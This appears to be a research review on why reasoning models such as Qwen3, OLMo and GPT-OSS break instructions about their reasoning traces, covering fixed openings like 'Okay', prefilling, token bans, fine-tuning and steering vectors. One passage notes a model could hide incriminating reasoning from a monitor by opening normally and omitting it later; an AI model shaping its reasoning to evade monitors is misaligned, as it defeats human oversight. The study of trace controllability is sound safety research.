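Models seem to break rules more often in longer answers partly because they have more chances to do so. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* reports that turning on thinking in the Qwen3 models it examines lowered compliance with rules about exact form by 8.5 points. A single stray token can break such a rule. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was only about 2 points. This comparison leaves out the pairs whose length changed most, so it may not give the exact effect of length, but the gap between the two losses is large.

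Long traces would also make trace compliance harder to train. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) points out that a reward for compliance penalises an entire trace for one local mistake. If only 5% of traces comply, a group of 16 has about a 44% chance of containing none that do. In GRPO, the model would learn nothing about compliance from such a group.

### Reasoning effort

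The most direct evidence on trace length comes from Nishimura-Gasparian's experiments for METR. GPT-OSS models have a reasoning-effort setting, and higher effort generally produces longer traces. Compliance fell as effort rose on both ReasonIF and CoTControl. The weights and questions were the same at every setting, so neither forgetting nor harder questions can explain the decline.

Fine-tuning both GPT-OSS models on obedient traces raised their compliance, but the trend with reasoning effort generally continued. The training examples averaged only about 400 to 1,250 tokens, so the models had little practice at obeying through a long trace. Longer examples might have made more difference.

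These results fit a loss of attention, but they fit equally well with longer traces giving the model more chances to fail, because each score covers a whole trace. Part of the decline on ReasonIF is automatic, since a longer trace is more likely to exceed a word limit. The effort setting may also change how a model reasons as well as how much it writes. Calculating the hazard at each effort level would help separate these two effects. If the curves for low and high effort coincided at every point that traces from both settings reached, higher effort would be lowering compliance only by making traces longer.

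### Difficulty apart from length

Harder questions usually lead to longer traces, so an apparent effect of difficulty could really be one of length. Kwon and colleagues therefore took each model's correlation between accuracy and trace compliance over ReasonIF's five sources of questions and adjusted it for trace length. They used a partial correlation,

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}},$$

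where $x$ is accuracy, $y$ is trace compliance and $z$ is length.

| Model | Correlation | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.768 | 0.790 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.768 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.387 | 0.101 |

The average correlation falls from 0.784 to 0.62, and all six values stay positive. This suggests that models obey less on hard questions for some reason besides length. Length seems to account for almost none of the correlation in the GPT-OSS models but more than half of it in Qwen3-235B.

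With only five sources, though, these estimates are very imprecise. An adjusted correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and only GPT-OSS-20B's does. The six models also answered the same questions, so they are not six independent tests. An analysis of individual traces would be much more informative.

One of Xiang's results suggests how difficulty could matter by itself. In the deeper layers of trained Pythia models, a prompt's influence faded faster when the text that followed was coherent than when its sentences were in random order. He proposes that coherent text gives the model more relevant recent material to attend to, which draws attention away from the prompt, but he did not test this. Reasoning through a hard problem might have the same effect, because each step depends closely on the steps just before it.

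### Repeating the instruction

If distance or dilution is the problem, repeating the instruction partway through the trace should restore compliance for a while. Existing experiments come close to this test, but none of them runs it.

Fu and colleagues improved compliance on MathIF by repeating the instructions at the end of the trace, but those instructions concerned the response, not the trace. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a similar method that puts the reminder at the beginning of the trace, which also improved answer compliance in several models. A reminder there is almost as far from the answer as the original instruction, so closeness can't be the only reason reminders work. It may help that the instruction now appears in the model's own reasoning, which would fit the register explanation better than this one.

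Lei and colleagues had models summarise their main conclusions at intervals during reasoning, so that these stayed close to the text being written. With three rounds of summaries, accuracy rose by an average of 1.65 points across 24 combinations of model and benchmark. This shows that bringing earlier material closer can be useful, but the study did not test obedience.

Kwon and colleagues did score the trace. When a model broke a trace instruction, they told it so, showed it the failed trace and asked it to try again. Average compliance rose by 16.6 points, although no model reached 45%. Much of this gain could come from the second attempt alone. If every attempt had an independent 15.6% chance of success, retrying the failures would add about 13 points even if the reminder had no effect. But models almost never follow some instructions, so a plain retry would probably add less. The models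 also tended to write shorter traces the second time, which made the word limit easier to meet.

A proper test would interrupt traces that had complied so far, insert either the instruction or a neutral sentence of the same length, and compare the share that break the instruction over the next few hundred tokens. A smaller share after the reminder would show that the instruction had become less effective than it could be. If the reminder helped more in traces interrupted later, that would be evidence that the instruction's effect fades, because a reminder that works by emphasis alone should help about equally at any point.

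### Answers come after the trace

Distance from the instruction doesn't easily explain why models obey better in their answers than in their traces. The answer comes after the trace, so every token of it is farther from the user's instruction, and more text can draw the model's attention away from that instruction. If obedience simply faded with distance, models should comply less in their answers than in their traces.

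This explanation can still hold if something renews the instruction's influence when the answer begins. Li and colleagues often saw attention to the constraints rise again in the answer when reasoning had improved compliance. The marker that opens the answer might prompt the model to check what the user asked for. But then the model treats the two parts of its output differently, so this explanation depends on the third one. The idea that longer text gives the model more chances to break the instruction avoids this problem, since an answer is usually shorter than a trace, regardless of its position.

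Length also cannot explain failures at the very start of the reasoning, such as those Chen, Mao and colleagues found when they asked models to open their thinking with a set sentence. It does not fit the gaps in ReasonIF very well either. Qwen3-235B's gap was much wider on grade-school arithmetic, where traces should be short, than on AIME, where they should be long. The AIME gap may be small partly because answer compliance was also lower there, which left less room for a difference. Still, a gap of nearly 70 points on the easiest problems must come largely from something other than very long reasoning. Length is a more plausible cause of a fall during reinforcement learning, when a single model's traces grow longer.

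## Where in the reasoning text the instruction is first broken

If long reasoning draws a model away from an instruction, the model should follow the instruction early in the trace and break it later. If the model treats its trace as a different register from its replies, it should ignore the instruction from the first word. The reward and forgetting explanations don't predict a position by themselves, because a skill that training doesn't reward, or that the model has forgotten, could fail anywhere.

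Even if the instruction's effect never weakened, most first violations in long traces would occur well after the opening. With a constant 1% chance of a violation in each sentence, only 1.6% of the 100-sentence traces that contain a violation would have their first one in the first sentence.

### Eight tasks and their scores

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer and colleagues looked for the point where a reasoning trace first breaks the instruction. They ran their main tests on Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and GLM-5.2, which range from 14 billion to 753 billion parameters. Each prompt placed an instruction about the reasoning trace before a multiple-choice question. The questions were mostly easy, and 93% came from two sets on common sense and school science.

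| Instruction | Type | Score for one trace | Does it constrain the first word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start each sentence with a marker, such as "BEEP" | Addition | Share of sentences with the marker | Yes |
| Number the sentences | Addition | Share of sentences numbered in order | Yes |
| End each sentence with a marker | Addition | Share of sentences with the marker | No |
| Omit a given word | Suppression | 1 or 0 | Rarely |
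| Avoid the first person | Suppression | 1 or 0 | Rarely |
| Use capitals | Style | Share of letters in capitals | Yes |
| Use leetspeak | Style | Share of replaceable letters replaced | Yes |
| Write in Spanish | Style | Share of the prose in Spanish, as judged by another model | Yes |

A single slip barely lowers the score on the six addition and style tasks. A trace that opened with a lowercase word and continued in capitals would score almost 1, so a low score means that the model broke the rule through most of the trace. On the two suppression tasks, one forbidden word reduces the score to 0.

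### The first word

Across all eight tasks, more than 63% of the responses that scored below 0.5 broke their rule at the first token. This figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because five of the eight constrain the first word. If failures were equally common in every task, and all the failures in those five tasks but none in the other three came at the first token, the figure would be 62.5%.

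The result is clearer for the four tasks where a program can check compliance token by token: capitals, leetspeak, markers before sentences and numbered sentences. Between 97.9% and 98.9% of failed responses broke the rule at the first token, depending on whether the prompt included an example of a compliant trace along with the instruction. Van Deventer and colleagues also examined responses from Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B to harder questions, including graduate-level science, and every one on these four tasks failed at the first token. The pattern is therefore not limited to easy questions.

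Length can't explain these failures, because the model has written no reasoning text when it chooses its first token.

However, these figures could undercount late failures. If only responses that scored below 0.5 count as failed, the figures leave out traces that complied for the first two-thirds and then broke the instruction. This can't matter much for the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which averaged at most 0.05 on each of the four tasks when the prompt gave only the instruction. It could matter for GLM-5.2, which averaged between 0.28 and 0.79.

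Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B fail so early because they nearly always start a trace with the same word. Without a trace instruction, "Okay" had 99.89% of the probability at the first position in Qwen3-32B and 99.52% in OLMo-3.1-32B. "Alright" had almost all the rest. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is, makes the concentration easier to picture:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Qwen3-32B's first word has an entropy of about 0.01 bits.

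Trace instructions hardly changed how Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B began their traces. "Okay" still had 99.40% of the probability in Qwen3-32B and 98.48% in OLMo-3.1-32B. GLM-5.2, which followed far more of the instructions, changed its opening more. It began 77.7% of its traces with "The question" without a trace instruction and 30.0% with one.

The instructions had some effect even on the models that ignored them. The researchers found the point where each response to the harder questions first broke its rule, then recalculated the model's predictions there with and without the instruction. In every combination of model and task, the instruction raised the average probability of a compliant token, but the total probability of all compliant tokens stayed below 0.25%. The increase counts against the strong version of the register explanation, in which instructions to the Assistant never reach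 whatever writes the trace.

Including an example of compliant reasoning in the user's message helped Qwen3-32B mostly on tasks where the rule left the first word free. Its average score rose from 0.16 to 0.57 on those three tasks, but only from 0.02 to 0.09 on the five that constrain the first word. The example barely helped OLMo-3.1-32B on any task.

### Supplying the opening

The model may break the instruction only because its opening is hard to change, or because its style is hard to change throughout the trace. In the second case, a trace that starts correctly should soon return to ordinary notes. Van Deventer and colleagues tested this by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of a trace for the model and letting it continue. They took between 1 and 64 tokens from a compliant trace for the same question and scored only what the model added. The table gives average scores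 when the prompt also contained the instruction.

| Instruction | Qwen3-32B: no prefill | 1 token | 64 tokens | OLMo-3.1-32B: no prefill | 1 token | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker before sentences | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Numbered sentences | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Marker after sentences | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Omit a word | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
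| No first person | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Capitals | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Leetspeak | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Averaged over the eight tasks, a single token raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.06 to 0.42, and 64 tokens raised it to 0.83. So most of Qwen3-32B's difficulty with addition and style instructions is in starting to comply. The weak version of the register explanation fits this result if the first words strongly influence which register the model writes in. It fits less well if note-taking habits are supposed to conflict with capitals or leetspeak in every sentence.

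With 64 tokens, the model might be continuing a pattern as it would in any document, but the instruction still had some effect, since scores were higher when the prompt contained it. The single-token results are harder to explain as imitation, at least for sentence numbers and leetspeak, because one token shows so little of the pattern.

OLMo-3.1-32B improved less, averaging 0.40 with one token and 0.49 with 64. Even with the longer opening, its scores for markers and numbering stayed below 0.5, so something other than the opening must also limit its compliance. The model may break the instruction later in the trace, but an average over the whole trace can't show where.

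Prefilling can also lower scores. With one supplied token, GLM-5.2's score fell from 0.77 to 0.05 for numbered sentences and from 0.64 to 0.42 for Spanish. The model could often start correctly without help, so the token may have replaced a better opening.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, that a short opening can change the language of a trace. They gave models general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and asked them to think in the language of the question. For Spanish questions, only 1% of the sentences in Qwen3-32B's traces were in Spanish. The share rose to 42% when the researchers started the trace with a Spanish sentence saying the trace would be in Spanish. In a smaller Qwen3 model, it rose from 1% to 96%. The effect on Qwen3-32B was much smaller than in the test by Van Deventer and colleagues,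 so its size depends on the opening and the questions.

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar opening on AIME problems, which usually require long traces. Averaged over 11 languages, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned in the requested language 46% of the time with an instruction alone and 98% of the time with the supplied opening. Starting in the requested language was therefore the main obstacle on hard problems too, though language may be a special case because a model tends to continue in the language it has already been using.

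Accuracy on those problems fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Because the weights and problems were the same, this comes closer to measuring $R_1 - R_0$, the effect of compliance on reward, than comparisons between separately trained models do. If the whole loss came from the extra traces in the requested language, each of those traces would be about 16 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. With a loss that large, outcome-only training would tend to reduce this kind of compliance.

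But part of the loss could come from the forced opening, and a model that reasons poorly in Swahili or Telugu may still reason well in capital letters. On grade-school mathematics, the same model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.7%.

### Banning the usual opening

Prefilling gives the model part of the solution. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they only banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word. The model had to choose from the remaining tokens and could then continue freely. Each remaining token $v$ gets the new probability

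$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(\text{Okay}) - p(\text{Alright})}.$$

When the prompt included a trace instruction, OLMo-3.1-32B assigned an average of 99.77% of the probability to the two banned opening words. Banning them makes every other opening about 430 times as likely, so the probability of a compliant opening could rise from 0.1% to 43%.

Average compliance rose from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo-3.1-32B. Adding a compliant example to the prompt raised these averages further, to 0.490 and 0.374. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the example alone raised the average to only about 0.06, so it helped much more once the model could not use its usual opening.

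The gains from banning the two words varied widely. OLMo-3.1-32B's score for Spanish rose from 0.06 to 0.78 and its score for capitals from 0.05 to 0.57, but Qwen3-32B's score for numbered sentences rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. Qwen3-32B numbered its sentences well after a single supplied token, so with only the ban it presumably began with some other opening that broke the rule. Adding the ban to the example could also lower a score. Qwen3-32B scored 0.69 at ending sentences with a marker when it had only the example, and 0.38 when it had both.

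A fixed first word, "Okay" or "Alright", explains much of the failure in these two models, but it can't explain all of it, because the averages are still low after the ban.

### Why suppression instructions behave differently

When the instruction is to omit a word such as "energy", a reasoning trace can open with "Okay" and still comply. The opening words usually don't break this kind of instruction, so changing the first word should help little, and the results fit that expectation. Even supplying 64 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 0.25 to 0.32 and did not raise OLMo-3.1-32B's score at all.

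A supplied opening also gives the model no pattern to continue, since a sentence without "energy" looks like any other sentence. The model must keep using the instruction in the prompt, even when the problem makes the forbidden word likely.

Avoiding the first person falls somewhere in between. Supplying one token hardly helped Qwen3-32B, but supplying 64 raised its score from 0.09 to 0.71, probably because a passage that long can establish an impersonal style. Banning "Okay" and "Alright" raised the score from 0.14 to 0.47. "Okay" may lead into conversational writing in which "I" soon appears, though the word itself doesn't break the instruction.

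Some of the difference comes from scoring, because a late violation counts in full against the suppression score but barely affects the others. A fairer comparison would score every task using both methods.

### Failures later in the trace

The transcripts that Nishimura-Gasparian published for METR include several traces that followed their instructions at first, so a fixed opening word cannot explain these failures. GPT-OSS-20B stopped alternating capitals partway through one trace, and in another it used the forbidden word "overlap" only at the very end. GPT-OSS-120B had to put the sentence "This reasoning is not suspicious" at both the start and the end of its trace, but wrote it only at the start.

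In another transcript, GPT-OSS-20B used several forbidden words before it seemed to try to avoid them near the end. If the only problem were that long reasoning distracts the model, we would expect its effort to weaken over the trace, not to appear late.

These examples can't show how common late failures are. Nishimura-Gasparian chose some by hand and drew the others at random from short responses, usually requiring that the original or the fine-tuned model had complied. The late failures are also a poor illustration of distraction by length, since the short responses contained little text to distract the model. The examples do show that models can start to comply and then fail, which tests that require compliance from the first word rarely reveal.

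The opening can't be the same obstacle in every model, either. Van Deventer and colleagues measured opening words in only three models, none from the GPT-OSS family, but they scored twelve models on all eight tasks. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 0.96 for Spanish and 0.75 for capitals, so it often started those traces correctly. Yet it averaged 0.06 for numbered sentences, which also constrain the first word, and 0.00 for word omission. Always opening the same way would have lowered its scores for Spanish and capitals too. The low numbering score may partly reflect strict scoring, because a model that numbers its steps instead of its sentences loses most of the credit.

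The choice of tasks limits what the first-token figures can show. If "Okay" breaks a rule that applies from the first word, a model that nearly always opens with "Okay" will nearly always fail immediately. Even without that early failure, the model might have lost track of the rule in many of these traces after 2,000 tokens, as the reasoning grew longer. Researchers could test this by writing instructions that take effect only after the first paragraph and measuring the violation rate at each position.

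Van Deventer and colleagues give a similar warning about safety. A model that wanted to hide something from a monitor could open with "Okay" as usual and leave out the incriminating part later, so failure at the first word is little evidence of whether a model can hide things.

### How an opening could become fixed

All these models had finished training, so the results show that some openings are rigid but not when they became rigid. The two models that open with "Okay" are not independent cases. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on about 2.25 million examples, and most of the reasoning traces came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, so OLMo may have learned its opening by imitating a closely related model.

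The developers then used preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Qwen3-32B generated the better response in each pair, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated the worse one. If both responses opened with "Okay", the probability of that word would cancel out of the comparison, so this stage would not have directly trained the model to use it more or less often.

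Imitation data can contain a fixed opening by design. For an experiment in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), the researchers had another model write reasoning traces for 2,674 training examples and told it to start each trace with "Okay". They obtained usable traces for 2,408 examples. A model trained on such data could learn the opening without any reinforcement learning.

Imitation can also set the overall style of a trace. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek rewrote its early example traces in a conversational, first-person style because users found that more engaging. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, more often wrote "we" or avoided the first person. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses used particular words at rates similar to DeepSeek-R1's.

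A model can fail at the first word without much reinforcement learning of its own. Qwen3-14B learned its thinking mode through supervised fine-tuning and distillation from larger Qwen3 models, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), and it averaged at most 0.03 on each task that constrains the first word. But the larger models had been through reinforcement learning. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one such stage for reasoning and another for general tasks in the training of Qwen3-32B, so the failure could have started in those stages and passed to Qwen3-14B through distillation.

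Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's output on one format. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on worked mathematics solutions in several formats, then rewarded them only for correct answers. The models quickly settled on a single format, usually the most accurate one. In one run, a format that started at 28% of outputs displaced one that started at 62% within one pass through the training problems. In another run, the less accurate format became dominant. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the formats were whole styles of solution, so the same process might not make a large model settle on one opening word.

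Outcome rewards can also remove a habit a model learned by imitation. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pattern of writing "Wait" disappeared between steps 20 and 40 of training on logic puzzles. In a run on mathematics, the model returned to the writing patterns it had before fine-tuning after about 100 steps.

Once an opening is nearly certain, though, further reinforcement learning would have trouble changing it. At the 99.89% measured in Qwen3-32B, every trace in a group of 16 rollouts would start with "Okay" about 98% of the time. Even if the developer rewarded compliance, few groups would contain a trace with a different opening to reinforce.

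A small change in the opening could therefore cause a large fall in compliance. Suppose a trace passes only if it obeys a rule from its first word, and opening with "Okay" breaks that rule. The compliance rate then can't exceed $1 - p(\text{Okay})$. If reinforcement learning raised the probability of opening with "Okay" from 60% to 99%, the maximum compliance rate would drop from 40% to 1%, even if the model still followed the instruction just as well after a compliant start. Researchers could look for such a change by tracking the opening words across training checkpoints.

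## Whether the ability is lost or merely unused

In some models, supplying one token or banning the usual opening restores much of the compliance without changing the weights, so at least part of the ability to follow trace instructions seems to survive reinforcement learning. If the ability were lost, restoring it should take about as long as teaching it from scratch, and practice on one instruction should help little with others. If it is merely unused in traces, a little further training should restore it quickly, even for instructions that training did not cover.

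GPT-OSS-120B usually wrote JSON in its answers when asked, so it can produce the format. It may have lost, or never had, the narrower ability to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning trace.

Each of the four explanations has a version that fits either result.

| Explanation | Version that fits a slow return | Version that fits a quick return |
|---|---|---|
| The reward ignores the trace | Rewarded habits have replaced other ways of writing a trace | Training has only made compliant traces less likely |
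| Lack of rehearsal | Later training has overwritten the skill | The skill remains, but instructions no longer trigger it |
| Different register | The model never learned to control its notes and must learn each format separately | The model can obey but does so only in replies |
| Long reasoning | The model can't keep to a rule over a long trace | The model can follow the rule when it attends to it |

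A quick return of obedience therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right, but it would count against the versions in the middle column. It would weaken the forgetting explanation most, because forgetting usually means that the skill is gone. It would weaken the register explanation least, because a model that already obeys instructions in its replies would only have to learn to do the same in its traces.

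How quickly a model regains the ability is, by itself, an imperfect test of whether the ability was lost. People relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time, and neural networks may do the same. Quick recovery is therefore evidence against complete erasure, but the ability may still have been partly lost.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of obedient reasoning, made by editing the model's own traces. They used simple rules to add capitals, JSON and disclaimers and to remove commas, and used another language model to translate or shorten the text. On 300 test items, ReasonIF compliance rose from 11% to 27%, a change of about five standard errors. Accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, but that is only about one standard error and could be chance.

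Compliance rose from 0% to 35% for the request for capitals, from 0% to 14% for disclaimers, and from 0% to 9% for JSON. Compliance with the word limit fell, perhaps because 28% of the edited traces for that instruction still broke their limits.

Kwon and colleagues then continued training on another 715 examples. Compliance with the word limit rose to 38%, above its original level, and overall compliance reached 44%. However, accuracy dropped to 68%, a nine-point loss that is harder to explain by chance. They attribute the drop to overfitting.

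Kwon and colleagues tested the model on the same six types of instruction they had trained it on, so their results don't show whether obedience carries over to other types. To test this, Nishimura-Gasparian, in his study for METR, trained GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on the ReasonIF instructions, using similarly edited traces, and tested them on CoTControl. He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. After training on 240 examples, average compliance on CoTControl rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The GPT-OSS models gained more than the Qwen3 models, and the effect on accuracy was mixed.

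Nishimura-Gasparian takes this as a sign that the ability was latent, because so little training is unlikely to teach a new skill. He also warns that the two suites have a similar structure and that both include an instruction to use capitals. Leaving out that instruction lowers the average gain from 5.9 points to 5.0.

The remaining overlap may be larger than this adjustment suggests. The biggest gains were for writing in upper or lower case, leaving out certain words, and adding given sentences. The models had practised writing in capitals and ending with a set phrase, which are similar to writing in lowercase and adding a given sentence. Most other instructions improved at least slightly, but compliance with the instruction to ignore the question fell. Obedience carried over, but mostly to instructions similar to the trained ones. If the models had only needed to learn that instructions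 about the trace matter, we would expect a more even improvement.

A model's compliance score can also rise while its reasoning gets worse. In one randomly chosen transcript, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B put "meow" between its words but no longer reasoned coherently.

### A single added vector

In an experiment published by Redwood Research, a much smaller intervention worked about as well as fine-tuning. An automated research system designed and ran the whole experiment on GPT-OSS-20B. People supplied the idea and access to METR's code, and condensed the system's write-up into a post. The figures are provisional because people mostly checked the write-up. They spot-checked that the code reproduced the results but did not review it in detail.

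The system first repeated METR's fine-tuning, which raised compliance with held-out formatting instructions from 1.6% to 13.9%. It then left the weights alone and trained one steering vector on the same data. At the model's tenth layer, every token $t$ has an internal state $h_t$, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The intervention replaces it with

$$h_t' = h_t + v,$$

where $v$ is the trained vector. Held-out compliance rose to 14.3%. The vector is the same for every token and prompt, so it can't contain the particular instruction. The model must still get that from the user's message.

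Without a formatting instruction, the vector produced no stray bullet points or capitals. This suggests that it makes the model respond to instructions rather than simply pushing it towards unusual formats. However, it also made outputs longer and caused more of them to degenerate. As with fine-tuning, most of the gain came from a few tasks.

To find out how the vector worked, the system used activation patching. It ran the model on the same prompt with and without the vector, then ran it again without the vector while copying in selected activations from the run that had it. Copying only the attention patterns from heads in six late layers recovered over 70% of the gain. The vector increased attention to the words that specify the format and barely changed attention to the rest of the instruction.

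This fits the idea that models fail because they pay too little attention to the user's request, but it doesn't show that their attention faded as the trace grew longer. The vector might have the same effect on a model that ignored the format from the first word because it treats traces as a different register.

The system also tried a vector that needed no training. It took the model's average activations over compliant traces, subtracted the average over non-compliant ones, and added the difference to the model's activations. This improved compliance somewhat in the trained categories, but compliance with the held-out instructions was 0%. So comparing the two kinds of trace did not yield a general direction for obeying instructions in the trace. One reader of the post wondered whether training had taught the model a trick that would fail with other prompt formats, and the experiment does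 not rule this out.

Redwood Research argues that one vector is far too simple to add a new skill, so the low scores may reflect a failure to draw out an ability the model already has. The argument is persuasive for the skill of writing in a given format, which the model presumably already had, since it can format its answers. It is weaker evidence about the model's history, because a vector could either restore a connection between trace instructions and this skill that reinforcement learning had broken or create that connection for the first time.

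### The low-rank objection

Another reader objected that reinforcement learning itself makes low-rank changes to a model's weights, so we should expect a small repair to be enough even if reinforcement learning caused the problem. On this view, an easy repair does not show that the ability was intact.

Suppose reinforcement learning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$. Any such change is a sum

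$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

in which each term combines two vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ gives its size, with the largest first. The rank $r$ is the number of terms. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a single term needs only about 8,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million for an arbitrary change.

There is good evidence that the largest term of each matrix's update can account for most of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only that term, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the starting model. On average, the resulting model had about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. The same did not hold for supervised fine-tuning and distillation, which changed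 the weights ten to a hundred times as much.

But the full updates are not low-rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters had not changed noticeably, yet the rank of the updates averaged over 99% of the maximum in the four models where they measured it. An update can have nearly full rank and still get most of its effect on reasoning from its largest term, because rank counts every term, however small.

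The smaller terms do seem to matter for obedience. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) removed them from five trained models and rescaled the largest term in the same way. IFEval scores fell by 3 to 7 points in four of the models and rose by 3 in the other. They report the starting model's score only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 78.7% before reinforcement learning, 78.2% after it, and 74.6% with only the largest term. The direction that improves reasoning may therefore harm instruction following by itself, while the rest of the update compensates. However, the rescaling exaggerates the effect of that direction, and IFEval does not measure trace compliance.

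The objection requires only that a small change can have a large effect on behaviour, not that the change is low-rank in the strict sense. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning show that such effects are possible. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that adding one trained vector per layer was enough to match the mathematics scores of models fully fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that the last layer's vector acted mainly on the first generated token, where it made words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Reinforcement learning could similarly favour an opening such as "Okay", which is enough to break many trace instructions.

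The objection is right that an easy repair can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the failure, but it gives little support to the idea that the skill is gone. If one small change turned obedience off and another turns it back on, the machinery for obeying was there all along. The objection also depends on the assumption that models lost compliance during reinforcement learning, and a repaired model is no evidence of that. The same experiments would probably have worked on a model that had never followed instructions about its reasoning text but always had the necessary skills.

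### How much compliance comes back

After all of these light interventions, which used about 240 examples or one added vector, the models still broke between 73% and 91% of their instructions. The interventions may have been too weak to bring out more of an intact ability, or the models may lack the ability to follow some of the instructions. Compliance also generally still fell with higher reasoning effort after METR's fine-tuning, so long traces may remain an obstacle.

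Heavier training can raise these low scores. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, the researchers had Qwen3-32B write a trace. An editor, part script and part GPT-5, found the first place where the trace broke its instruction and replaced as little text as possible, and the model continued from there. The researchers repeated this up to ten times, discarded traces that still failed, and trained the model only to produce the replacements, which averaged fewer than two tokens each. A typical run took 700 to 850 training steps.

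The table compares this method with several others. The trained instructions are the six from ReasonIF. The unseen ones require a draft answer between tags, a fixed sequence of labelled sections, or a comparison of two approaches. The last column gives accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems when no trace instruction is given.

| Training | Trained instructions (%) | Unseen instructions (%) | Olympiad accuracy (%) |
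|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating whole edited traces | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating GPT-5's whole responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits only, from a fixed set | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits only, renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The most revealing comparison is between imitating whole edited traces and learning only the edits from the fixed set, because both used the same text. The model did far better when training concentrated on the few tokens where it had gone wrong. If it had lost the ability to write compliant traces, it should have benefited from imitating all of the text. This suggests that it could already write most of a compliant trace and needed help only where it would otherwise have gone wrong. Weighting may explain part of the difference, since a few corrected tokens have little influence on a loss averaged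 over a whole trace.

The rise from 2% to 68% on unseen instructions also suggests that the ability was unused. The training generalized much more broadly than in METR's study, since a fixed sequence of sections has little in common with capitals or missing commas. But every training prompt put its instruction in a marked block of "thinking guidelines". The model may have learned to apply whatever appears in that block to its trace, and might do worse with an instruction in ordinary prose. Several hundred training steps are also enough to teach something new, so this result is weaker evidence of a latent ability than the same gain from a lighter intervention would be.

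GRPO did worse even though it rewarded compliance directly, but this is not evidence that the ability was gone, because reward can be slow to teach a rare behavior. In the toy model used for the first explanation, imitating a compliant example raises the logit by $\eta(1-p)$. A reward of 1 for complying and 0 otherwise raises it by only $\eta\,p(1-p)$ on average, because the model has to comply by chance before it is rewarded. Starting from $p = 0.01$ with $\eta = 0.1$, reaching 50% compliance takes about 56 updates by imitation and about 1,080 by reward. GRPO's rescaling would shrink this difference without removing it.

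The results for individual instructions fit this account. JSON compliance started at 0% and stayed there in all three GRPO runs. Compliance with the request for capitals also started at 0% but averaged 38% afterwards, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. We would expect such variation if some runs happened to produce compliant traces much earlier than others. When edits were renewed during training, compliance with both instructions reached about 95%.

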